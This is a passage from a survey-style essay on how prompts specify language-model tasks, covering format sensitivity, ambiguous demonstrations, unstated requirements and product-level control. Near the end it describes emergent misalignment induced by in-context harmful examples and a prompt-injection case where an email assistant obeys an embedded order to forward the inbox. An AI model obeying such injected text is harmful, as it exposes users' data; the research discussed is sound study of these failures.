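That defence doesn't work without examples. With none, T0++, a version of the instruction-tuned model T0 trained on more datasets, scored 78% both with a good instruction and when the text between the two sentences was "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered that question as written would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. The pair of sentences seems to have been enough to make T0++ judge something like entailment, whatever the instruction was. On average, though, T0++ did better with proper instructions than with any other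 kind of template, and was the only model in the study to do so.

Webson and Pavlick conclude that models don't use instructions the way people do. They rejected the possibility that the models were just ignoring the templates, because misleading and null templates slowed learning. But for GPT-3 only the null templates made a difference, so it could have been treating any text between the two sentences as filler.

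### Colons, capitals and spaces

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, keeping the examples and their order the same. They wrote rules for changing the capitals, spacing, separators and option numbering of a format like "Passage: … Answer: …". For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten formats and measured the spread, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

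The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, was 76. Both are probably underestimates, since ten random formats are unlikely to include the best and worst ones. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not get rid of the spread. OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 formats.

On a typical task, a user who picks a reasonable format loses only a few points, but the user cannot know whether the task is typical. The problem is worse for anyone comparing models, because a benchmark that uses one fixed format can favour one model by accident. When one of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models led the other by at least 2 points in one format, it trailed by at least 2 points in another format about 14% of the time.

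### Choosing the prompt with hidden data

When accuracy depends this much on the prompt, the usual way to find a good one is to try several on labelled examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) object that this still relies on a labelled dataset but doesn't count it. A result with five examples in the prompt may depend on hundreds of others used to choose the wording. They call this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the few examples are all the labelled data available, both for the prompt and for choosing it.

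By this definition, GPT-3's results were tuned. Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of examples on development data and, according to Perez and colleagues, different phrasings as well. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, Brown and colleagues also divided the probability of each answer by its probability after only "Answer:", much as contextual calibration does, because this raised accuracy on the development data.

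Zero-shot results can have the same problem. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, classifies the photographs in the ImageNet benchmark without training on them. But Perez and colleagues noticed from its published code that the developers had tuned the prompts and label names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million labelled images. OpenAI reported a gain of 5% from tuning the prompts alone.

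To find out how much this matters, Perez and colleagues tested nine models, from 82 million parameters up to the full GPT-3, on LAMA. LAMA is a benchmark of facts, such as where Dante was born, grouped into 41 relations. For each relation, they used five examples to choose among about 12 prompts. One method, cross-validation, puts four of the examples in the prompt, checks the probability the model assigns to the right answer for the fifth, and repeats this until each example has been held out. They did this for all 120 orders of the five examples and kept the prompt with the best average.

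The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and achieved only 20% to 40% of the possible improvement over an average prompt. With the full GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice, and about one time in twenty its choice was 40% worse than average. Neither more computation nor having up to 40 examples helped, at least on the smaller models where the team could afford to test this.

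Five examples are too few to measure a prompt's accuracy precisely. If a prompt is right 60% of the time, its score on five independent examples has a standard deviation of about 22 points, which would hide a 6-point advantage. Reducing the standard deviation to 2 points would take about 600 examples. Cross-validation on probabilities gets more information from each example than counting right answers does, but evidently not enough.

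Selection effects can't account for GPT-3's largest gains, such as the near doubling of the Romanian translation score after one example, but they could account for its narrow wins. GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned BERT-Large by 2.8 points on SuperGLUE, and an effect as large as the one on LAMA would be enough to reverse that. Nobody has shown that selection produced this lead, and developers normally tune systems like BERT-Large on development data too. But the comparison included BERT-Large's training set and left out the examples used to develop GPT-3's prompts.

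The objection also applies to Branwen's argument that a bad prompt may have caused a failure. A better prompt may well exist, but a user with five examples usually can't identify it.

Lu and colleagues found a partial solution to this problem for the order of the examples. They had the model write new inputs, such as film reviews, and discarded the labels it wrote with them. They tried each order on these inputs and preferred the orders whose predictions were spread most evenly over the labels. They measured evenness by the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of predictions each label gets. With two labels, an even split has an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 95% to 5% has 0.20.

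Choosing example orders that give balanced predictions raised the largest GPT-2's average accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%, not far from the 86.1% achieved by choosing with labelled data. The method works because the bad orders are mostly those that give lopsided predictions. It assumes that the right answers are spread fairly evenly across the labels, which is true of many benchmarks but not of a filter for rare abusive messages.

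### How much of the variation comes from scoring

All of these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and most used base models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the measured sensitivity to prompts comes from how benchmarks score answers, not from the models. Benchmarks often score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the option labels. A model may be about to give the right answer in another form, in which case its score depends on how well the prompt's format suits the scoring method.

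They wrote 12 templates and tested seven instruction-tuned models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the full replies were right, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, the ordinary scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, and its results were steady without a judge.

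This probably explains part of the earlier findings on format, because Sclar and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the permitted answers. It doesn't explain the failures from reordering examples. A model that calls nearly every review negative gets the positive ones wrong, however its answers are scored. If a program has to read the answers, an answer in the wrong form is a real failure, because the form was part of the task.

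Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which the researchers take as a sign of stability. But for the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the share was almost half. Average accuracy can still stay the same, because the questions a model gets wrong only after a change of template are roughly balanced by the ones it newly gets right.

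Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found the same thing with a smaller change. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, 100 times each, beginning with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy on one question was 61 points higher with one opening, while on another question it was 63 points higher with the other. These are the most extreme of 198 comparisons, but differences that large over 100 attempts aren't chance. Across the whole set, the difference almost vanished, and neither opening was reliably better.

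So a benchmark average can be steady even if the answer to a particular question changes with the wording. The average may be what matters to a developer who runs thousands of similar requests, but someone asking a single hard question may get a different answer depending on whether they say "please".

### Whether newer models are steadier

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether larger models and instruction tuning make results less sensitive to the prompt. Both might be expected to help, since larger models were sometimes steadier in the early experiments, as the full GPT-3 was on film reviews, and instruction tuning exposes a model to many phrasings of the same request. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were more robust, but also work in which strong models did much worse with the least favourable wording. *Prompt-agnostic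 Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models still do worse on valid instructions phrased in unfamiliar ways. *Order Matters* (2025) still found it difficult to identify example orders that work well in general.

Tests of more recent models don't show a clear improvement either. In *Brittlebench* (2026), changing individual words lowered the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as those of open models, although padding the prompt affected it relatively little. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's attempt to carry out an instruction. Within each family, the larger models tended to be more sensitive to the instruction's wording. Reasoning first made GPT-5.1 steadier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less steady. Results from this specialised task may not carry over well to ordinary questions, but they are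 evidence against assuming that size or reasoning will remove the sensitivity to wording.

The strongest evidence that models' answers stay steady under rewording comes from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026). It gave models situations such as rain falling on both an unframed watercolour and a healthy dog in a waterproof coat, and asked which they would deal with first. Rewording 262 of these prompts produced no statistically reliable change in how often four models put the living subject first. But this result is also an average, so opposite shifts on individual prompts could have cancelled out.

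## How much of the writer's intention examples and descriptions convey

A model could ignore every irrelevant change of wording and order and still do the wrong task, because a prompt can fit more than one. Suppose someone labels four reviews and asks a model to label a fifth:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| "The best noodles in town" | 1 |
| "Fresh bread and a wonderful soup" | 1 |
| "A comedy without a single joke" | 0 |
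| "The sequel is worse than the original" | 0 |
| "A gripping thriller with a superb cast" | ? |

Every positive review here is about food, and every negative one is about a film. If the labels stand for sentiment, the thriller review should get a 1, but if they stand for topic, it should get a 0. This is underspecification, which means that several conflicting behaviours would satisfy the specification. More examples of the same two kinds wouldn't settle which rule is intended, but a single labelled complaint about a restaurant would, because its label would be 0 under the sentiment rule and 1 under the topic rule.

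On the Bayesian account of prompting, both rules explain the four labels equally well, so the model's prior determines which one it follows. The model performs the task the writer intended only if the prior favours that task or something else in the prompt rules out the other rule.

### Which rule a model follows

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave prompts like this, each with 16 examples labeled "0" or "1", to the original GPT-3 and to text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned successor. They tested the models on 1,200 inputs for which the two rules gave opposite answers, so a model with no preference would follow each rule half the time.

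The original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 both strongly favoured sentiment over topic, and over simpler features such as the length of the review or the presence of the word "food". They differed on pairs of sentences labelled for entailment. In some prompts, the entailment labels coincided with the genre of the text, such as government documents or fiction. The original GPT-3 followed the genre 87.9% of the time, and text-davinci-002 only 28.7%. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the newer model to similar tasks. That would help a user who wants to label entailment but hinder one who wants to sort the sentences by genre.

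The researchers also tried to steer both models towards the less usual rule, such as genre or length. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed that rule, averaged over many pairs of rules.

| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Labels that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5 | 54.7 |
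| An explanation after each example | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Half of the examples fit only the intended rule | 65.5 | 51.6 |

The instruction did not help the original GPT-3, which was not trained to follow instructions. The last row is more surprising. Eight examples that contradict the other rule should lead any learner that relies on its data to the intended rule, but text-davinci-002 still followed it only about half the time. Meaningful labels worked slightly better, though they add no evidence about which rule fits the examples.

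The results behind these averages differ widely between features. Labels that named the genre raised the rate at which text-davinci-002 followed it (government or fiction) from 28.7% to 95.5%. Labels that named whether the two sentences shared the same words lowered the rate for that feature from 39.2% to 36.0%, and eight unambiguous examples raised it only to 51.9%. A description seems to work best when it names something the model already tends to detect.

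### People and models with the same ambiguous task

People have to guess at intentions too. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models identical prompts made of simple sentences. "The hawk is in the canyon" might be labeled X and "The director is in the museum" labeled Y. X could then stand for animals or for outdoor places, so the next sentence, "The hiker is in the meadow", would be Y under the first rule and X under the second.

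In one experiment, the prompt contained two such examples and an instruction that either named the category or said that it was withheld. When the instruction named the category, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003 came close, but the other models, including the original GPT-3, did poorly.

When the category was withheld, people could only guess, except when the intended rule, out of two possible ones, was whether the sentence contained a negation, as in "Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio". In that case, they answered every question correctly, apparently because the negation was so conspicuous that they assumed it was the point. The models showed no such tendency. A writer who relies on what seems obvious to people may therefore give a model too little information.

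In a second experiment, the researchers always withheld the category and gave participants the right answer after each of 20 sentences. In principle, participants need only a few examples to identify the rule. The first example shows which letter goes with which value of each feature. Each later one has an even chance of ruling out the wrong rule, because the researchers varied the features independently. After five examples, the chance that both rules still fit is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%.

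Text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the 96 human participants, but every model fell well short of an ideal learner, which answers perfectly once only one rule fits the examples. Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling text-davinci-002's performance superhuman, because some participants may have been tired or distracted by the end.

To find out where this ability comes from, the researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on only 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two, where it caught up with text-davinci-002. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve performance. So the model seems to have learned a general way of using the examples to choose between rules. This may also explain why text-davinci-002 succeeded, because some of the instruction-tuning data combined an instruction with a few examples.

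The same model's poor results with Si and colleagues' unambiguous examples are harder to explain. One difference is that Tamkin and colleagues used simple categories of meaning and left out features such as punctuation, while Si and colleagues included several features that the model tended not to use. A few examples may be enough to determine which of two rules a model follows when it has no strong bias towards either, but not enough to overcome a strong bias.

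Asking the model which rule it is following doesn't reliably reveal a misunderstanding. After 20 examples, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 often failed to name the category, even on tasks they performed well.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested a more practical case, in which a company uses text-davinci-002 to write commands that create online storage for its employees. The prompt had two examples, both for people with Japanese names, and both happened to place the storage in Japan. For employees with other kinds of names, the model sometimes changed the location, and it did so far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of the same origin, still stored in Japan, almost eliminated the problem for that group. But the person who wrote the prompt would first have to notice that the two examples shared anything besides the command.

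### The worth of a description in examples

A description and a set of examples can convey the same task. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured how many examples a description can replace when fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters. One version of the model had a generic classification layer, whose outputs had no connection to words. The other received each input as text with a blank to fill. For example, it received a passage about posthumous marriage followed by the question "can u marry a dead person in france?", and had to supply "Yes" or "No".

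They trained both versions on increasing amounts of data. If the generic version needs 1,000 examples to reach a certain accuracy and the prompted version needs 300, the prompt is worth 700 examples at that accuracy. Averaged over the range of accuracies both versions reached, the prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a large entailment dataset, 750 on yes-or-no questions and 280 on RTE, a small entailment dataset. On WiC, the word-sense task GPT-3 had failed, the prompted version needed about 420 more examples than the generic one.

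Only part of this value came from describing the task. As a control, Le Scao and Rush replaced answers such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On MNLI, this version was worth about 3,350 examples more than the generic one, so the meaning of the answer words contributed very little. With enough data, the model could learn what the names stood for. On RTE, the version with names did worse than the generic one, so the meaning of the words mattered there.

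These figures apply to a prompt combined with training. Bayesian statistics offers a way to make the same comparison when the weights stay fixed, because a prior can count as a number of observations. Suppose a description says that about 80% of the reviews in a batch are positive. A Beta(8, 2) prior treats this as equivalent to having already seen ten reviews, eight positive and two negative. After n actual reviews, of which k are positive, the estimated share is

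(8 + k) / (10 + n)

If three of the next ten reviews are positive, the estimate is 11/20, or 55%. That is halfway between the 80% in the description and the 30% in the data, since each counts as ten observations. A Beta(80, 20) prior has the same average but counts as 100 observations, so the estimate would be 83/110, or about 75%. A more confident description keeps the estimate closer to its own figure, which helps when the description is right and hurts when it is wrong.

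### Specific descriptions and reliable ones

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, apply this idea to in-context learning, using normal distributions instead of Beta ones. They define a description's effective sample size as the number of extra demonstrations a predictor would need to do equally well without it. That number depends on the description's specificity, which is how narrowly it defines the task, and its reliability, which is the probability that it is about the right task. For example, an outdated instruction can be very specific and still describe the wrong task.

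In their theory, the task is a linear function with d unknown weights, much like the functions Garg and colleagues used. They measure specificity by a number c, on a scale where each demonstration adds about 1. If a description is certain to be relevant and little else is known about the task, it is worth about c + d + 1 demonstrations, or 106 with five weights and c = 100.

A small chance that the description is irrelevant removes nearly all of this value when there are no demonstrations. Let p be the description's reliability and v the initial uncertainty about each weight, measured as a variance. Even if the description is perfectly exact when relevant, the best possible prediction from it has an average squared error of

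(1 − p²) d v

Without the description, t demonstrations determine about t of the d unknowns and leave an error of roughly (d − t)v. The two errors are equal when t = p²d. With five weights and a 10% chance of irrelevance, t is 0.81 × 5, or about 4 demonstrations, however specific the description is.

When a description might be irrelevant, demonstrations restore much of its value because they help show whether it is relevant. In one calculation, a description with c = 100 and a 10% chance of irrelevance was worth 4.7 demonstrations at first and 83.5 after the predictor had seen 100. A vague but reliable description that also started at 4.7 fell to 0.45 because the demonstrations had already supplied the same information. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend including demonstrations with any instruction that might be wrong.

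Demonstrations can also make an incomplete description more useful. A description that specified three of the five weights was at first as useful as 3.2 demonstrations, because most of the error came from the other two weights. After 100 demonstrations had filled in those two, the description was as useful as 44 demonstrations.

To test language models, Nguyen and colleagues used a simpler task, in which a model had to predict the next number in a list. The numbers varied around a hidden average with a standard deviation of 60. A description might say that the average came from a normal distribution with a mean of 510 and a standard deviation of 10. It then counts as 60²/10² = 36 observations. If the list contains 548 and 431, which average 489.5, the best prediction is

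(36 × 510 + 2 × 489.5) / 38 ≈ 509

The table gives the description's effective sample size for three of the models, compared with an ideal predictor that receives the same information. The last two columns show a test in which one in ten descriptions is wrong and the prompt includes a warning of that 10% chance. The researchers did not run that test on Gemma.

| Predictor | Reliable, no reasoning | Reliable, with reasoning | 10% wrong, no reasoning | 10% wrong, with reasoning |
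|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | – | – |

Without reasoning, none of the models tested got even a third of the available value from the specific description. With reasoning, these three got essentially all of it. They relied on the same descriptions less when the prompt overstated the uncertainty in them, roughly as they should have, which shows they were not simply trusting the description because it was accurate. Even with reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 fell somewhat short of the ideal, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic mistakes.

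The best answer in this test can be calculated entirely from quantities stated in the prompt, so reasoning may help mainly by giving the model room to do the arithmetic. Ordinary instructions don't include a standard deviation or the probability that they are out of date. The result shows that some models can weigh a description correctly against examples, but not how well they judge the specificity and reliability of an ordinary request.

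### Worked examples in recent models

Demonstrations used to help with mathematics because worked examples got models to reason before answering. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such examples still help on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the harder MATH benchmark. They used instruction-tuned models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series with up to 72 billion parameters, and asked for step-by-step reasoning in every prompt.

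After correcting the scoring, Cheng and colleagues found that strong models generally did at least as well on GSM8K without examples as with them. Common scoring programs took the last number in a reply as the answer, while the prompt told models to put the answer in a box. Without examples, the models often boxed their answers and lost marks for it. Examples had seemed to help mostly because they showed the models a layout that the program could read.

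The contents of the examples also mattered little. In most settings, replacing half of their tokens with "XXX" did not reduce accuracy much. Higher-quality solutions written by stronger models worked somewhat better than the standard ones and occasionally beat using no examples. But weaker and older models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, improved significantly with ordinary examples even under the corrected scoring. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the examples supply steps these models struggle to produce on their own.

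Examples can make a capable model perform worse. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of prompt on GSM8K, trying between one and 16 examples. The last two columns give the best accuracy for each kind.

| Model | Problem alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Human-written examples | Model's own examples |
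|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Human-written examples lowered the score of Mathstral, a model specialised for mathematics, by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues think that matching an unfamiliar style and format interferes with solving the problem. The model's own solutions demonstrate the same task in a familiar style, and using them as examples lowered the score much less, which supports this explanation. However, the researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer, so this method still needs a labelled dataset.

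For Llama, a general-purpose model, adding the human-written examples raised the score by 13 points over the problem alone. Adding a single phrase instead did slightly better, but Llama's best result came from using 16 of its own solutions as examples. Demonstrations can therefore still help a model that doesn't reliably reason step by step unprompted.

The same experiments show that examples can be an inefficient way to convey a format. GSM8K's solutions end with four hash marks and the answer. After one example, a program looking for that pattern found the right answer in only 3.0% of Qwen's replies. When the researchers asked Qwen to restate its answer as a single number, 86.9% were right, so it had been solving the problems but not following the format. The program found the right answer in 81.1% of replies with 16 examples, and in 83.3% with one example and an explicit instruction about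 the format.

These findings cover mathematics benchmarks and open models released in 2024 or earlier, most of them fairly small. Developers train such models on large numbers of worked solutions, so a few more in the prompt can hardly add much. Examples can matter more in classification. *PRL* (2025) presents a method that uses reinforcement learning to write prompts, some of which include examples. Removing the examples from these prompts significantly reduced accuracy on several classification tasks. This test favours examples, because the method itself had put them in the prompts, but it shows that they aren't always redundant.

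Kossen and colleagues' task of identifying which of two people wrote a private message is a clearer case. The instruction contains no information about how either person writes, and fully describing their styles would be difficult, but a set of labelled messages shows the difference. Examples should help most when they contain information that neither the instruction nor the model's training supplies.

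### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

A developer may have intentions that neither the description nor the examples mention. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, give the example of a travel assistant. Its prompt sets a friendly tone and rules out handling bookings, but doesn't specify whether the assistant should warn about bad weather or mention visas. A user could therefore follow its itinerary to the border without knowing they need a visa.

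To measure how often models fill such gaps, the researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's requirements, then checked whether the output met all 20. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. On average, though, leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6%.

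Models met 70.7% of the unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as a weather warning. Format requirements suit nearly any reply, so developers have probably trained models to meet them by default. Requirements for particular circumstances are also easier for developers to forget. Models would have met 65.2% of the requirements that the researchers took from real prompts even if the prompts had omitted them, so developers often spell out what a model already does.

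Even if a model correctly guesses a requirement that the prompt leaves out, its replacement may not. When Yang and colleagues switched to newer versions of the same models, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer who had not written down that requirement would probably have had no test for it.

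Stating every requirement isn't a good solution either. When Yang and colleagues put up to 19 requirements into one prompt, accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19%, with the largest drop in the smaller model. Automatic methods that test each requirement and revise the prompt accordingly raised accuracy by 4.8% on average, and one that selects which requirements to state shortened prompts by 43%. But these methods can only test requirements that someone has already identified. The study's own list also only approximates what developers want, since GPT-4o helped compile it and a requirement needed approval from just one of three human reviewers.

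In other cases, the writer states the requirement but places it far from the request. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asks a model to log anomalies in a stream of events. The accompanying 40,000 tokens of documentation include a rule that a skipped event number requires a particular warning label. A model that spots the missing number but omits the label still fails.

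Zhong and colleagues studied CL-Bench, a benchmark of 1,899 tasks with long documents and a total of 31,592 grading criteria. They classified 55.4% of the criteria as specifications, meaning local rules about things like format, order or required checks, 22.6% as tests of content, and the rest as ambiguous. They could trace 95.5% of the specifications to the task or its documents, but 76.7% could be recovered only from the surrounding documents, not from the user's request.

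GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the criteria but satisfied every criterion on only 22.6% of the tasks. Only 281 tasks, about a fifth of those that failed, missed exactly one criterion, so Zhong and colleagues overstate when they describe most of the failures as near misses. The missed criterion was a specification in three-quarters of these 281 tasks. Methods that help a model find relevant passages brought almost no improvement, probably because they search for text related to the request, and a rule about warning labels may have little obvious connection to it.

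The researchers then had the model list the requirements it could find before answering, check its draft against the list and correct it. This raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.1 completed from 22.6% to 28.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B improved by similar amounts. When the researchers shuffled the lists between tasks, the score fell below its starting point, so the gain depended on having the right requirements and not just on the extra checking. GPT-5.1's lists covered 94.4% of the specifications in the criteria, yet it still failed more than 70% of the tasks, so it evidently found the writer's requirements more easily than it met all of them in one answer.

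## Who specifies a model's behaviour once the prompt can do it

When a prompt leaves something open, the model's behaviour depends on choices that other people have already made. Before GPT-3, behaviour depended mainly on the choices of the people who built the dataset. To change what a classifier trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank counted as a favourable review, someone who disagreed with the labels had to supply new ones and retrain it.

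In 2020, people with access to GPT-3 could specify a task by describing it. Gwern Branwen collected many early cases. Sharif Shameem asked for "5 buttons, each with a random color and number between 1–10", and GPT-3 wrote the code, though requests like this sometimes needed small corrections. Andrew Mayne used it to recommend books and hold conversations with historical figures such as Ada Lovelace. Neither had to build a dataset first. But OpenAI decided who got access, and many others used GPT-3 only through products companies had built on it.

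### AI Dungeon and the five sources of specification

One of those products was AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game from the company Latitude. A player types an action, such as opening a door, and the model continues the story. Players could take the story almost anywhere they could describe, and some used the game as a cheap way to experiment with GPT-3. The player's text was one of five things that shaped the reply.

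| Source | How it specifies behaviour | In AI Dungeon |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the training text | Their writing makes some continuations more likely than others | People who had written web pages, books and adventure stories |
| The model's developer | It chooses the training text, tunes the model and sets terms for its use | OpenAI |
| The company building a product | It writes the fixed parts of the prompt and chooses the settings and filters | Latitude, which also chose stories for fine-tuning |
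| The user | They type a request | The player |
| Other text in the prompt | The model takes it into account, whoever wrote it | The story so far, much of it written by the model |

Unlike the others who specify a model's behaviour, the people who wrote its training text didn't know they were doing so. If heroes in online fantasy stories usually draw a sword when a stranger walks in, a model trained on those stories will tend to write heroes who do the same.

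Latitude's founder, Nick Walton, explained in August 2020 that the game cut off some of the model's output and that the company sometimes changed the settings without telling players. Latitude also had the older GPT-2 write the first reply to any opening a player made up, to stop people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3. Anyone who tried to test GPT-3 by writing a careful opening and judging the first reply was therefore testing GPT-2.

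OpenAI's part became visible in the spring of 2021, when Tom Simonite reported in *Wired* that OpenAI had found players generating sexual stories about children and had told Latitude to stop it. Latitude introduced a filter, which also caught innocent text such as a mention of an 8-year-old laptop, and its staff began to review flagged private stories. Many players objected to both the filter and the reviews, but they could not undo either by writing a better prompt. Latitude could hardly refuse OpenAI because it depended on OpenAI for the model.

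### Whether people without expertise can specify a task

Even users who are free to ask a model for anything still have to write prompts that work. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied ten people who weren't AI experts as they tried to improve a chatbot that talks someone through a recipe. The participants used a tool called BotDesigner to rewrite the chatbot's instructions, chat with the result and test new instructions on earlier conversations, which could show whether a fix for one conversation had spoiled another.

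The participants mostly didn't test their changes that way. They reacted to whatever had just gone wrong, and when new wording worked once, they tended to consider the problem solved. After a single failure, they were often ready to conclude that the model couldn't do what they wanted. They also wrote instructions much as they would for a person and were reluctant to include examples of good replies. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues attribute much of this to expectations people carry over from instructing one another.

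A study of ten people using one tool can't show how common these habits are, and later models are better at following plainly worded requests. But judging a prompt by one conversation is still a mistake with any model whose answers vary. Researchers who tried to choose prompts using only five labelled examples did little better.

Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) found similar difficulties with code in a larger experiment, reported in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*. They had 120 beginners at three academic institutions describe small programming tasks to a model. The students saw examples of a function's inputs and outputs and had to turn these demonstrations into a description in words. They struggled to write the prompts and to edit them when the code was wrong.

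Beginners may struggle to write prompts because they don't know the technical vocabulary, or because they don't realise how much information the model needs. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance Beats Style*, compared these explanations, partly by changing the technical terms in students' prompts. The information in a prompt predicted success better than its vocabulary did, and students who had left something out often got stuck making trivial edits. This suggests that lay people need help with special wording less than they need help noticing what they haven't said, which professionals also find hard.

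The consequences are milder for someone using a chatbot than for someone building one. As Yang and colleagues point out, a user's prompt is usually for one occasion and succeeds if it eventually yields one satisfactory answer. The prompt behind a product has to work for thousands of conversations that its author will never read. After 2020, ordinary users gained much of the control they needed for one-off prompts. Participants in the recipe chatbot study needed control over a chatbot's behaviour across many conversations, and they gained much less of it.

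### Flawed examples as part of the specification

A user can also specify something without meaning to. In 2021, OpenAI introduced Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code. In the paper describing it, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtly buggy code than when it contained correct examples. Telling Codex to write correct code didn't remove the difference, which grew with model size.

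This happens because Codex learned to predict code, and in a file full of small mistakes, the next function probably contains mistakes too. The user meant the existing code as material to work on, but Codex also used it as evidence of how well written the next part should be. Larger models are better at picking up such evidence, which would explain why the gap grew with model size.

Chen and colleagues described the failure as misalignment rather than a lack of ability. They defined a model as misaligned if it doesn't do what the user wants, even though it is able to do so and can tell the difference between doing it and not doing it. Codex was able to write better code, since it did so after correct examples. The failure affects beginners most, because they are most likely to have subtle bugs in their code and least likely to notice that the model has added more.

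Later work found a broader version of the effect. Afonin, Andriyanov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, filled prompts with harmful answers on one narrow subject, such as bad medical advice, and then asked about something unrelated. With 64 such examples, three leading models gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 2% to 17% of the unrelated questions. With 256 examples, the highest rate was 58%. When asked to reason step by step, the models took on a reckless or dangerous persona in their reasoning for about two-thirds of the misaligned answers.

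The polite conversations in Askell and colleagues' prompt had the opposite effect, making models less harmful. Few users would fill a prompt with hundreds of harmful answers, and with 64 examples most replies were still acceptable. But the result suggests that the writer of a prompt can specify more than the task its examples demonstrate.

### How a model mistakes data for instructions

Modern products often put text into the prompt that neither the user nor the company wrote. An email assistant, for example, has to process whatever strangers send. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks such an assistant to read the latest message. The message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to its sender, and the assistant obeys. The programmer Simon Willison named this kind of attack prompt injection in 2022.

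The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name or an address. If a program pastes that text into a command of its own, the database may run both. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

A language model has no separate channel for instructions. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next from all of them. Chat systems insert special markers to show where the company's instructions end and the user's message or a web page begins, but the model has to learn in training how much weight to give those markers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the common diagnosis that models lack any built-in mechanism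 for telling instructions from data or for deciding which instruction takes priority.

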